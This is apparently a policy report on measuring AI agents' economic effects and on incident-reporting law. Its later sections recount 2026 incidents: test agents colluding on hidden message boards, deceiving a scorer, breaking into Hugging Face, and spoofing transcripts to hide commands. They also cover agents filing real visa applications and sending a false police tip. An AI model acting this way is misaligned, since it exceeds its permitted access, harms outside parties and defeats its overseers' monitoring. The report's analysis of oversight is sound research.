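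When researchers cannot randomly assign who gets an agent, they often compare how much two groups changed, such as software firms that adopt coding agents and firms that do not.

| | Releases before | Releases after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopters | 100 | 140 | +40 |
| Non-adopters | 100 | 120 | +20 |

The difference-in-differences estimate subtracts one change from the other:

(140 − 100) − (120 − 100) = 20

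A before-and-after comparison would have attributed all 40 extra releases to agents. The estimate of 20 is correct if adopters would also have reached 120 without agents, an assumption known as parallel trends. The groups can start at different levels, but then the researcher has to choose whether to assume that, without agents, both would have grown by the same number or by the same percentage. If the adopters had gone from 200 to 280 releases, the estimate would be 60 if they would otherwise have gained 20, as the others did, and 40 if they would otherwise have grown by 20%.

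Firms choose whether to adopt agents, and their reasons can bias the comparison. If the adopters had just won large contracts and hired more programmers, they might have reached 135 releases anyway. The true effect would then be five releases, and the other 15 would come from the contracts and hiring. The comparison can also understate the effect. If firms adopted agents because they were struggling, and would have reached only 110 releases without them, the true effect would be 30.

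Researchers can check whether adopters and the comparison group followed similar trends in the years before adoption. This detects adopters that were already growing faster, but it doesn't detect other changes that coincide with adoption, such as when a firm hires ten programmers and buys agents for them in the same week.

Staggered introduction can also bias estimates when the effect of agents grows over time. Suppose firm A gets agents in January, and its monthly releases rise by ten that month and by another ten in February. Firm B gets agents in February, and its monthly releases rise by ten. Comparing B's change in February with A's gives an estimated effect of zero, although agents helped both firms. The comparison should be with a firm that does not have agents yet.

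### Twice as many pull requests

He et al. studied a medium-sized software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of using AI to double output per engineer within a year. They counted merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues review before they become part of the program. The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The developers used Cursor and Claude Code, so the study measured the combined effect of AI coding tools, including agents, and cannot isolate the effect of agents.

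Pull requests per active developer more than doubled, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. To find out how much of this increase came from AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI tools, adjusting for changes that affected everyone in the same month. They did not compare users with non-users directly, because early adopters had been far more productive than their colleagues even before adopting the tools.

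The main estimate from He and colleagues is a 1.46-fold increase at the level of use reached in April 2026. About 12% came as soon as a developer started using AI, and the rest built up with use. The researchers acknowledge that the later increase is less certain, because productive developers also accumulate more AI-written code. When they summarised the effect as a single step, their basic model gave 42%. Two methods that compare adopters only with developers who had not yet adopted AI gave 14% and 18%, neither of which was statistically significant at the 5% level. The researchers think these methods understate an effect that grows with use. That is reasonable, but the range of estimates is a good reason to trust the direction of the result more than its size.

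The gap between 1.46 and 2.09 is also hard to interpret. Much of the remaining increase reached all developers at once in early 2026. The study's design removes any change that all developers share, but AI may have caused this one too, for instance through better models or automated reviewers. He and colleagues therefore put AI's effect on the whole company between about 1.5-fold and 2.09-fold.

The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change did not rise. Reversals per developer increased about 1.4-fold at April 2026 levels of use, but total output grew faster. The stable share is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. It is weaker evidence that quality held up, because people have to notice a flaw before they reverse it, and they were reading less of the code. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%.

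### From lines of code to downloads

Demirer and colleagues followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub in one of the few studies that measure agents separately from other AI. They compared three kinds of tool. Autocomplete suggests code as a person types. Supervised agents, such as Claude Code on a developer's own machine, edit files while the developer watches. Autonomous agents work on a task unattended and submit a finished pull request.

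The researchers matched each adopter with a developer who had been similarly active one year earlier. They avoided comparisons within the same year because many apparent non-users may have been using AI privately. They assumed that, without the tools, adopters' activity would have changed as their matches' had a year before. The table shows the estimated increases 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. A commit is a saved set of code changes, and a release is a version that the developer publishes for others to use.

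| Outcome | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Autonomous agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% | 658% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | No separate estimate |

Adding up the commits row gives the study's headline figure of about 180% more coding activity, and the releases row gives 30%. Measuring lines of code would suggest that supervised agents multiply output more than eightfold, while counting releases would suggest an increase of a fifth.

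People are often quicker to adopt a new tool when they are about to be busy, which could inflate all of these figures. Demirer and colleagues checked this by applying their method to two products without AI. GitHub Pro subscribers showed no lasting increase in commits, but adopters of Docker, a tool for packaging software, showed a lasting increase of 23%. Even if the whole Docker increase were bias, most of the 109% increase for supervised agents would remain.

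The figures for autonomous agents count the agents' own commits and pull requests, which were by definition zero before adoption. If an agent wrote code that its user would otherwise have written, the user's own output would fall, and that loss would appear in the column for supervised agents. The 34% is therefore closer to a measure of the agents' activity than of their effect, although the sum of the columns accounts for this substitution.

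The estimates for commits and releases also come from different groups of people. The release estimate excludes developers who had published nothing in the weeks before adoption, leaving 2,800 Claude Code users, compared with 17,346 for commits. Those 2,800 were probably more active than average, and supervised agents raised commits by 217% among the least active quarter of developers but by only 62% among the most active. This difference may explain part of the drop from commits to releases, but it is unlikely to explain all of it, because Demirer and colleagues found a similar decline among developers at different levels of activity.

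Their own explanation is that people still have to review, test and assemble the code. They fitted a simple model of production to the autocomplete figures. In this model, if output at one stage rises by a factor G and people's work at the next stage stays the same, output at the next stage rises by a factor of

(0.75 × G⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

Doubling the code would raise the next stage's output by 43%, and an unlimited supply of code would raise it by only 59%. When the formula is applied five times, from lines of code to releases, releases can increase by at most about 9%. Demirer and colleagues call the model highly stylised, and the exact limit should not be taken literally. The model does help explain why agents that also prepare pull requests could matter more than tools that only write code faster.

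An increase in app releases does not necessarily mean that users benefit. New iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month before the spring of 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026, but the total number of ratings that new apps received in their first three months stayed roughly flat. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings grew from about 79% to 86%. Downloads of new apps on the Android and Chrome stores did not rise either. The additional apps may be poor, or people may have no more time to look for apps than before. This part of the study is a before-and-after comparison, and the stores do not record whether a developer used an agent or any other AI. The data also leave out software that companies write for their own use, where an agent could save a great deal of work without affecting store downloads or ratings.

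### Call centres and the limits of timing

Employment statistics are even further removed from the agents' logs. According to Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026, the number of call-centre workers worldwide was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. It had fallen year over year in each of the latest eight quarters, and in no other quarter since 2009. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots.

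Revelio Labs, a workforce data firm, also compared call centres with other office work in middle-income countries. The two moved together until ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Call centres then stalled or shrank while other office work kept growing. This is better than a before-and-after comparison because it rules out a general slump in office jobs. But it cannot separate AI from anything else that affected call centres in particular, such as customers' growing use of websites and apps, or cuts after heavy hiring during the pandemic. The comparison group also includes workers who use AI.

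The data contain no measure of AI use, let alone of agents. A stronger test would be whether the call centres that introduced AI first, or let it handle the most calls, also shrank the most. That test would also need to account for where the jobs are. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Fortune that countries can trade labour more easily when AI reduces language barriers. AI could then reduce call-centre work in one country and increase it in another.

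Asking managers about the cause is quicker but no more conclusive. In a survey by the consultancy Gartner (2026), 31% of 321 customer-service leaders had made or were planning layoffs of frontline staff in response to AI. The figure includes planned layoffs that may not happen. Managers also have to judge what they would have done without AI, and they may prefer to blame new technology for cuts that falling sales made necessary. The question was about AI in general, not agents specifically.

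*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) makes a closer comparison using payroll records from ADP, the largest US payroll software provider. Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by 16% in occupations highly exposed to AI, relative to less exposed ones, while employment of experienced workers remained stable. The study controlled for shocks to individual firms, so cuts across an employer's whole staff would not produce the result. The result also held when technology firms were excluded. However, an occupation's exposure reflects what AI could do there, not whether a given employer used it. The study also covers AI in general rather than agents specifically, and its data end in September 2025.

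### What business surveys ask

Official surveys could supply part of the missing information on use. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release* (2026) describes a sample of about 1.2 million businesses, each surveyed every 12 weeks for a year. Researchers can therefore see roughly when a firm started using AI and compare its answers before and after. Between December 2025 and May 2026, 17–20% of US businesses used AI, according to the Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

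Other surveys give far higher figures. The American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence* cites a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, which found that 69% of firms used AI. In the Dallas Fed's *Special Questions* (2026), two-thirds of 313 Texas firms used AI. Weighting partly explains such gaps, because most firms are small and large firms use AI more. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, reports that 18% of firms use AI, or 32% when firms are weighted by employment.

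The wording of the Census question also affects measured adoption. Until November 2025 the question covered AI used in "producing goods or services", and since then it has covered AI used in any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026). A workshop whose only AI is the accounts agent might have answered no to the old question and yes to the new one, so a researcher who dated its adoption from these answers would get the wrong month.

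The Census Bureau proposes to ask businesses regularly about generative AI and AI's effect on their number of employees, and to add a question about AI's effect on new employees, according to Learn Laws' *Census Bureau Seeks Public Input on Expanded Business Survey* (2026). The added question is useful because AI's effects may appear as slower hiring instead of higher unemployment, as Irwin and Brown point out in *1m+ missing jobs* (2026). But employers would have to estimate what their staffing would have been without AI, so their answers would be more valuable alongside their actual payroll data.

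EU countries run a common annual survey of businesses, which firms in Ireland must answer by law, according to the Central Statistics Office's *Survey on ICT Usage and E-commerce in Enterprises 2026* (2026). ITU's *Measuring AI uptake in the EU surveys on ICT usage* (2025) lists the survey's AI topics, including what firms use AI for and how they obtained it, but does not list agents separately. In 2025, 11.8% of EU businesses used AI to analyse written language and 8.8% used it to generate language, according to The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies*. An accounts agent that reads invoices and emails suppliers could fall into both categories, but so could a chatbot that only summarises letters. A question about whether the AI can make payments or change records without a person's approval would distinguish the agent from the chatbot.

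### The records that researchers would have to join

Researchers would need at least four sets of records to find out whether the accounts agent changes how soon suppliers get paid and how many bookkeepers have work.

| Record | Who holds it | Detail needed | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent use | Deployer | Each workshop's start date, monthly payments and approval settings | Covers only the deployer's own customers |
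| Outcomes | Banks, suppliers | Payment dates, days late, money lost | Does not show whether an agent paid |
| Employment | Tax and payroll offices | Hours, new hires and departures by occupation | Tasks can change while job titles stay the same |
| Complaints | Banks, ombudsmen, deployers | Date, type of problem and the firm that paid | Many people complain to nobody |

A business registration number could link the workshop's entries in all four sets of records. A statistical office could then join the records and publish only totals, if the holders agreed to share the data or the law required them to.

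The records must also include workshops that never used the agent, and must start well before any workshop started using it. The deployer has no reason to collect either kind of data. Without them, researchers can only compare outcomes before and after adoption among customers who chose to sign up.

Stein and colleagues suggest that governments request data on the volume of model use in each region and compare it with economic outcomes there, which would be less intrusive because no firm would need to be named. However, regions that use more AI usually differ in other ways, such as having more technology companies, so researchers would still need to compare changes over time. Figures for all model use would also combine the use of agents with the use of chatbots.

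### People who never chose to use an agent

All these designs start by dividing people or firms into users and non-users, and treat the non-users as unaffected. Agents often act on other people, so this can be badly wrong. Suppose 200 people want one of 100 restaurant tables, and without agents each half of the group would get 50. One half then starts using booking agents and gets 80 tables, which leaves 20 for the others. Difference-in-differences gives

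(80 − 50) − (20 − 50) = 60

The users gained 30 tables, the non-users lost 30, and the total did not change. The estimate is twice the true gain to users, because it counts the harm to non-users as part of the agents' benefit.

A similar problem may affect the software studies. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the number of pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled. If developers who did not use AI spent more time reviewing their colleagues' code, they had less time to write their own, and the comparison would make AI look more productive than it was. Automated review also spread to everyone, which may have had the opposite effect and made AI look less productive.

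*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) provides some direct evidence of the burden. In this survey of 239 code reviewers, 77.8% reported having more pull requests to review since pull requests written by AI, including agents, became common. The answers are recollections and there is no comparison group, so the survey cannot show how much of the increase AI caused. But it reached people who bear a burden from the tools whether or not they use them, and a study of the tools' users alone would have missed those who don't.

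Reviewers at least know that something has changed. The timber merchant may notice only that a customer pays later than it used to. Someone a workshop would have hired as a bookkeeper does not appear on its payroll and cannot know that the job would have existed. The proposed US questions would also miss some of these effects, because only businesses that report using AI would receive them. A merchant that uses no AI would not be asked about the customers' agents that pay its invoices.

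Researchers can measure such effects by varying how many people around a non-user have agents. The software company could choose towns at random and offer its agent to 10% of workshops in some and 60% in others. Researchers would then compare suppliers, and workshops without the agent, between the two groups of towns. If suppliers waited 24 days for payment in the 10% towns and 27 days in the 60% towns, the three-day difference would be an estimate of the delay caused by wider use. This method works only if the effects stay mostly within a town. A supplier who sells to the whole country would deal with agents from both groups, so the comparison would understate the delay.

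## Legal duties to report and the investigation of incidents

Most of the records that researchers need belong to companies, which usually decide what to share. Laws in the EU and some US states require some AI companies to report some incidents. As of December 2026, these laws mainly cover disasters and the makers of the most powerful models, and none would require anyone to report the forged invoice.

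### Who must report, to whom and how fast

| Rule | Who has the duty | Trigger | Recipient and deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 72 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Putting a system on the market | No routine report; the provider must keep collecting and analysing data on performance | Starts 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system |
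| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | A death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights | National authority: 15 days, but 10 for a death and 2 for critical infrastructure | Starts on the same dates |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", the EU's term for the most capable ones | A serious incident | EU AI Office: without undue delay | In force |
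| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | Providers that signed it | A serious incident, including a serious cybersecurity breach | AI Office: 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | Voluntary, in use |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations | A "critical safety incident" | Office of Emergency Services: 15 days. A suitable authority: 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since 1 January 2026 |
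| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models, meaning the most advanced ones | Essentially the same as in California | The state: 72 hours | Starts at the beginning of 2027 |

Article 72 comes closest to the monitoring described in earlier sections, because it requires a provider to study how its system performs for as long as customers use it. But in June 2026 the EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems, as Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt note in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026). They add that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk. That label depends mainly on the field of use, such as education or the courts, so the duties would probably not apply to an agent that pays a workshop's bills, even after 2027.

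SB 53 has a narrow trigger. According to the copy of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a critical safety incident is one of four things:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) that results in death or injury
- harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident
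- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

Even 10,000 payments to forgers, totalling €42 million, would fall far below the threshold for damage. Fischer and Presta (2026) report in *AI Goes Off Script* that New York's law and a similar one in Illinois, both of which take effect at the beginning of 2027, shorten the deadline but barely change the definition. They found no case in which an agent's break-out had clearly met that definition.

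*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence about AI risks, so that lawmakers need not choose between acting too early and acting too late. But a law whose reporting trigger is almost never met generates very little evidence, which matters for measurement as well as enforcement. From 2027 California must publish an annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed, and a total of zero would mostly reflect the law's narrow definition of an incident rather than how agents behaved.

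### The Hugging Face break-in under these rules

The break-in at Hugging Face happened in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability with the usual safety filters switched off. Agents got out of the test environment and into Hugging Face's live systems.

On 10 August Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told state legislators that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, the news site Mission Local reported. Three of the law's four categories of reportable incident clearly do not fit, since they require death, injury or enormous damage. The deception category is a closer call. The law excludes some evaluations from that category alone, and only if they were designed to elicit deception, whereas OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's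 AI Law* describes the exclusion more broadly, saying that it covers the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

METR later found that some agents had falsified parts of their transcripts, which could count as subverting the developer's monitoring. The law would also have required a materially higher catastrophic risk, so California's conclusion may well be right. But Snow stated that conclusion 16 days before METR published its evidence.

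OpenAI notified the EU, although it is unclear whether it had to. Fischer and Presta point out that the break-in caused no death, injury, infrastructure failure, infringement of fundamental rights or serious harm to property. The European Commission's guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but the guidance is not binding. The Act also may not apply, because it covers models that companies put on the EU market, and about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

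The AI Office judged OpenAI's report insufficient and opened an investigation. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and fine companies up to 3% of global turnover, though the unit responsible had only 36 staff at the time, according to The Next Web. OpenAI also reported a separate incident from the spring, in which its agents took over a dormant German wiki and exchanged messages there. A Commission spokesperson confirmed that report but would not say when it arrived, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Without the date, outsiders cannot judge whether OpenAI reported the incident "without undue delay".

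### METR's investigation

None of these rules required an independent investigation. OpenAI invited one, which METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They accepted no payment, but OpenAI gave them about $400,000 worth of free model use for the analysis. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. METR says the removals left out nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

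The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems and had to request data. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had found by looking for signs of intrusion. This sample cannot show what share of agents took part, because it leaves out agents that did nothing suspicious. After METR pointed out gaps, OpenAI searched for agents that had accessed the agents' message board, which brought the total to about 1,300 transcripts. METR then picked 100 messages from the board at random and tried to trace each one to a transcript. From this it concluded that it had transcripts for the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity.

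The test was ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must attack a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data, the "flag", as proof. The ExploitGym paper estimates that 30–40% of the programs cannot be attacked in the specified way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. Some noticed traces of other agents in a shared store of software packages, and on 8 July one of them began leaving messages there. OpenAI had meant the agents to work in isolation, but by 13 July about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

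Within hours the agents had worked out how to calculate the flags. Their written reasoning shows that they expected the automated scorer to read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained by other means. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, but the agents organised large projects to deceive it, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. On 10 July, one agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. The next day another became able to run code on the company's servers, and about 700 agents joined the attack. Many recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task.

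OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on the benchmark. If there were 20,000, then 6% were on the message board and 3.5% took part in the attack. Neither figure can serve as a rate for agents in ordinary use, where few people set impossible hacking tasks and switch off the safety filters. METR's evidence is much more useful for explaining how these agents came to cooperate than for estimating how often agents would cooperate elsewhere.

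Agents developed a way to make the transcript show one command while the computer ran another. In one trial, a command that should have printed "REAL" appeared in the transcript with the output "SPOOFTEST". At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained such falsified steps. The ones METR found were all small, obvious tests, but it could not rule out subtler ones. A separate record held by the receiving service is therefore useful even when an agent's operator is honest, because the agent may have corrupted the operator's log.

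### What METR could not establish

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so METR delegated much of the reading to agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents made mistakes that the investigators did not catch for some time, and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models in the attack. METR noticed no lies in the model's analysis but is not confident that it would have detected them.

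Other gaps arose because OpenAI limited the investigation to seven questions and to the period from 26 June to 13 July. These limits excluded earlier message boards, which agents had used since May, and the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure. METR did not assess whether the safeguards worked, how far the security breach extended, whether the agents used the same board to attack other targets, how training had produced the behaviour, or how well OpenAI had responded.

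The last of these omissions is important because staff had seen warning signs. *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them* (Singh, 2026), drawing on OpenAI's technical report, says that security staff discovered a message board weeks before the break-in and advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. When agents later disrupted the shared software store, OpenAI took it offline, but those leading the response did not know about the board. They fixed the flaw they had found, the evaluations resumed, and the agents set up a new board. OpenAI says that its current monitoring of written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, but it was not running on these tests.

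METR also acknowledges that voluntary access creates a conflict. It knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators again, and this influenced what it wrote and redacted, though it stands by its conclusions. According to The Decoder, METR has said that a full investigation, including causes in training and whether the planned fixes would work, could take weeks or months. In six days, METR reconstructed much of what the agents did. It had agreed not to ask why OpenAI failed to stop them, and six days would not have been enough to find out.

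### Months before anyone is told

KQED reported that Hugging Face noticed the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own test. In other cases, the affected organisation learned of an incident only when the AI company told it. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI discovered the breach later and waited about a month before telling the government in September, by writing to a general public inbox. OpenAI has since apologised and said it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

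*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes the second case, which came from a test at Anthropic. A model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised. Anthropic reported the episode to the government and disclosed it publicly in October.

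The Hugging Face break-in and the visa applications both arose in testing. So did Gemini's break-ins at three companies, which Google disclosed nearly two months later, when *The Wall Street Journal* asked about them. The Medicare case is harder to classify, because Fischer and Presta call the agent one of OpenAI's own and discuss it alongside break-outs from tests, but that does not establish what the agent was doing at the time. None of these accounts describes an agent working for a customer.

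Agents may misbehave as often when working for customers as they do in tests, but the misbehavior is less likely to be found. Companies keep full transcripts of their tests, and in 2026 several went back and searched them. Their records of customers' agents are less complete, and they delete much of what they have within weeks, so they are more likely to miss a false application that an agent files for a customer than one it files in a test.

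Reporting deadlines do not shorten the time it takes to discover an incident. Another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July, which Anthropic detected in late September and reported to the police in early October. Under a 15-day deadline that starts at discovery, Anthropic could have reported on time even though the police had held the false tip for about two months. SB 53's reporting form must include the date of the incident, but the law does not require the date of discovery. Adding the discovery date would let the state check whether a company met the deadline and measure how long companies take to notice what their agents did.

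### Proposals for wider reporting

The research organisation GovAI argues that existing rules do not reliably ensure that companies report incidents, that independent investigators examine them, or that other developers learn from them. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that the public learned of the recent cases from independent research and from disclosures by AI companies, government evaluators and the victims. It recommends that governments extend mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents in training, evaluation and internal use, and that they require independent investigation of the most serious incidents.

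*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) uses a working definition of a near miss as an event that could have caused harm but did not. OpenAI's discovery of the first message board might have qualified. If OpenAI had reported it then, an outside authority would have known about the board weeks before the break-in, but might also have judged it harmless, as OpenAI's security staff did.

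GovAI's other recommendations would make investigations easier and more useful. Governments would specify which data developers must preserve and require more reliable ways to attribute an action to an agent. Developers would have to plan fixes, authorities would check that the fixes were made, and the lessons would be shared with the rest of the industry. Preserving data is the most urgent recommendation for agents in ordinary use, because model providers may delete their records before anyone complains.

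In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026), who work with Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, respond to New York's law by objecting to the focus on a few large developers. The law covers companies based on the money and computing power used to train a model, but Matias and Zhang argue that an agent's risk depends more on its autonomy, its tools and the setting in which it works. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto demonstrated a computer worm that ran on publicly available models and adapted as it spread. The developer of such a model cannot observe what others do with it, so a reporting duty that applies only to developers would miss these incidents.

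Matias and Zhang therefore want independent reporting that covers the whole supply chain, with common standards for reports and their analysis. In the invoice example, this would cover the software company and the bank. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, earlier proposed combining mandatory reports with voluntary ones and reports from the public, and creating an independent agency to investigate significant incidents.

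Parts of such a system exist. Anyone can report a critical safety incident in California, but the Office of Emergency Services is required to review only developers' reports and can choose whether to review those from the public. The EU has opened confidential channels for reporting suspected violations, according to JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026), but these are for employees and users, and the timber merchant is neither.

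The US federal government has taken a voluntary approach. In October 2026 NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published practices for incidents in the training and evaluation of advanced agents. Hoefer explains that the guidance defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that compromise the limits or human oversight its operator set up. An incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. By this definition the visa applications look like a control incident, although they caused almost no harm.

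Under the guidance, companies should preserve evidence, keep tamper-resistant logs, reconstruct what the agents did and find the root cause before resuming work. The guidance also defines near misses and sets up channels for reporting them. It is much closer to what GovAI wants than SB 53 is, but it is voluntary. It does not cover customers' use of agents or actions that an attacker caused, for example by hiding instructions in a document. A customer's agent that pays a forged invoice would be outside its scope for both reasons.

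In November 2026, a California state report recommended broader incident reporting, mandatory independent testing and the power to order an emergency shutdown, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The legislature would have to turn these recommendations into law.

### Objections and replies

Wider reporting would cost money, mostly for finding and investigating incidents rather than for writing the reports. California's form requires only a date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use of the model. METR's six-day investigation, by contrast, used about $400,000 in computing alone, which a small software company could not afford for every misdirected payment. This is a good reason to reserve full investigations for serious cases. Matias and Zhang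 also recommend shared infrastructure to make reporting cheaper, partly because New York's law gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting.

Authorities could also receive more reports than they can read. When Mission Local asked about the Hugging Face case, California's emergency office replied that SB 53 is not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. Anthropic's search of its test transcripts flagged 9.2 million but found only four serious incidents. A duty to report anything suspicious would have made those four hard to find among the other reports, whereas a duty to report confirmed access to an outsider's system would have produced only a handful of reports. A duty to report near misses is harder to limit, since almost any error could have caused harm in other circumstances. A rule could start with specific events, such as an agent's escape from a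 test environment.

Reports may also reveal weaknesses that attackers can use. California's SB 53 therefore exempts incident reports from the state's public records law and requires officials to consider cybersecurity and trade secrets before passing them on. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, takes a similar view in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), which calls for timely notification of "the right sets of actors". Confidentiality protects other potential victims while a flaw remains open, but there is little reason to keep a report confidential after the flaw has been fixed. If reports stay confidential permanently, outside researchers will see only California's anonymised annual totals and cannot check how officials classified a case.

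The hardest objection concerns liability. Hoefer notes that a candid report, which may record what engineers knew and when, would help prevent the next incident but would be just as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor. A company that expects a lawsuit may investigate less thoroughly or write less down. GovAI suggests testing safe harbours, which legally protect companies that report early and honestly. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposed protection from liability that arises from taking part in reporting, and penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting.

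If such protection covers only the report, the timber merchant can still claim the €4,200 using the bank's records, but if it also covers the incident, the merchant bears the loss so that the company will report it. The narrower protection seems fairer, but it may not reassure a company whose own report is the best evidence against it. That uncertainty supports GovAI's suggestion of a pilot.

Defenders of voluntary disclosure can point out that OpenAI and Anthropic published detailed accounts that no US law clearly required. But those accounts are difficult to compare. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), an analysis by the Institute for Security and Technology, found that three disclosures from the summer each gave a different level of detail, with AISI's the most complete, and asked what a standard form should contain. When disclosure is voluntary, companies that disclose nothing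 also look safer than those that disclose incidents.

### Reports about a system that keeps changing

Gardhouse and colleagues make a more basic criticism, which would apply even if companies reported every serious incident. They argue that the EU AI Act assumes that an AI system has clear boundaries when it is deployed, that its risks stay fairly stable afterwards, and that the law can divide responsibility neatly between the companies involved. Agents fit these assumptions poorly because they choose their own steps and work in many settings. Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that periodic oversight does not equip regulators to supervise agents or to intervene when necessary.

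They illustrate the problem with an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude ran a small office shop. The first version lost money. A later version, with a better model and oversight tools, did much better in Anthropic's offices. The same system then lost more than $1,000 at the headquarters of *The Wall Street Journal*, where it gave away a games console and ordered live fish. An accurate report on its performance at Anthropic would still have misled the newspaper. The experiment covered only one system at two sites, but it shows how much an agent's results can depend on the people it deals with.

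The criticism applies less to Article 72, which calls for data collection throughout a system's life. But the provider collects that data, and the authority normally hears about a problem only after a serious incident. Suppose the accounts agent makes a million payments a month and usually loses one. A faulty update in June raises that month's losses to 50 before the software company fixes it. No single loss is large enough to trigger an incident report. An annual report would show 61 losses in 12 million payments, or about five per million, although the rate was 50 per million in June and one per million in every other month.

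Monthly figures would show the jump only after merchants noticed they hadn't been paid, which may take five weeks or more. The company could act sooner if it tracked a measure that changes immediately, such as the share of payments going to account numbers it has not seen before. A regulator could require an alert when that share rises sharply, without receiving every payment record.

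## Who may see the records, and who could do the measuring

A regulator that receives an alert about unusual payments has to trust the software company's count unless someone else can check the underlying records. The companies with the best records have reasons not to search them for failures, and most people who would have a reason to do so can't access the records.

### The possible monitors

Model providers have the widest view of how agents behave. A provider could compare how one model handles invoices for hundreds of software companies, and it has the staff to build tools such as Clio. But it earns its money from the agents it would be assessing, and it may be legally barred from sharing what it finds. Rao and colleagues write that logs can contain personal data that a company cannot share without consent, and that privacy promises to business customers can also rule out sharing.

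Deployers have the fullest logs but often lack the skill or the motive to study them. Their motive depends partly on who bears the loss from errors. A software company that refunds its customers for mistaken payments saves money by finding errors early, but it gains little from finding them if its contract leaves the loss with the customer.

A bank does not sell the agent, and it already employs people who study fraud. It can confirm that money moved and whether any of it came back. It could also require agents to carry an identifier when they use its service, which would give it some power over how they behave without any new law. But it may not want to publish how many bad payments it let through.

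Regulators and statistical offices start with no records, but some can demand them. Companies may answer a statistical office more honestly than a regulator, because the office publishes totals and does not punish firms for what they report. A regulator can investigate one company and order a correction. In the EU, national authorities and the AI Office share enforcement of the AI Act, and Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents blur the boundary between their responsibilities and could delay intervention. One authority might be responsible for an accounts agent and another for the model it runs on. Both would need technical expertise that governments struggle to pay for.

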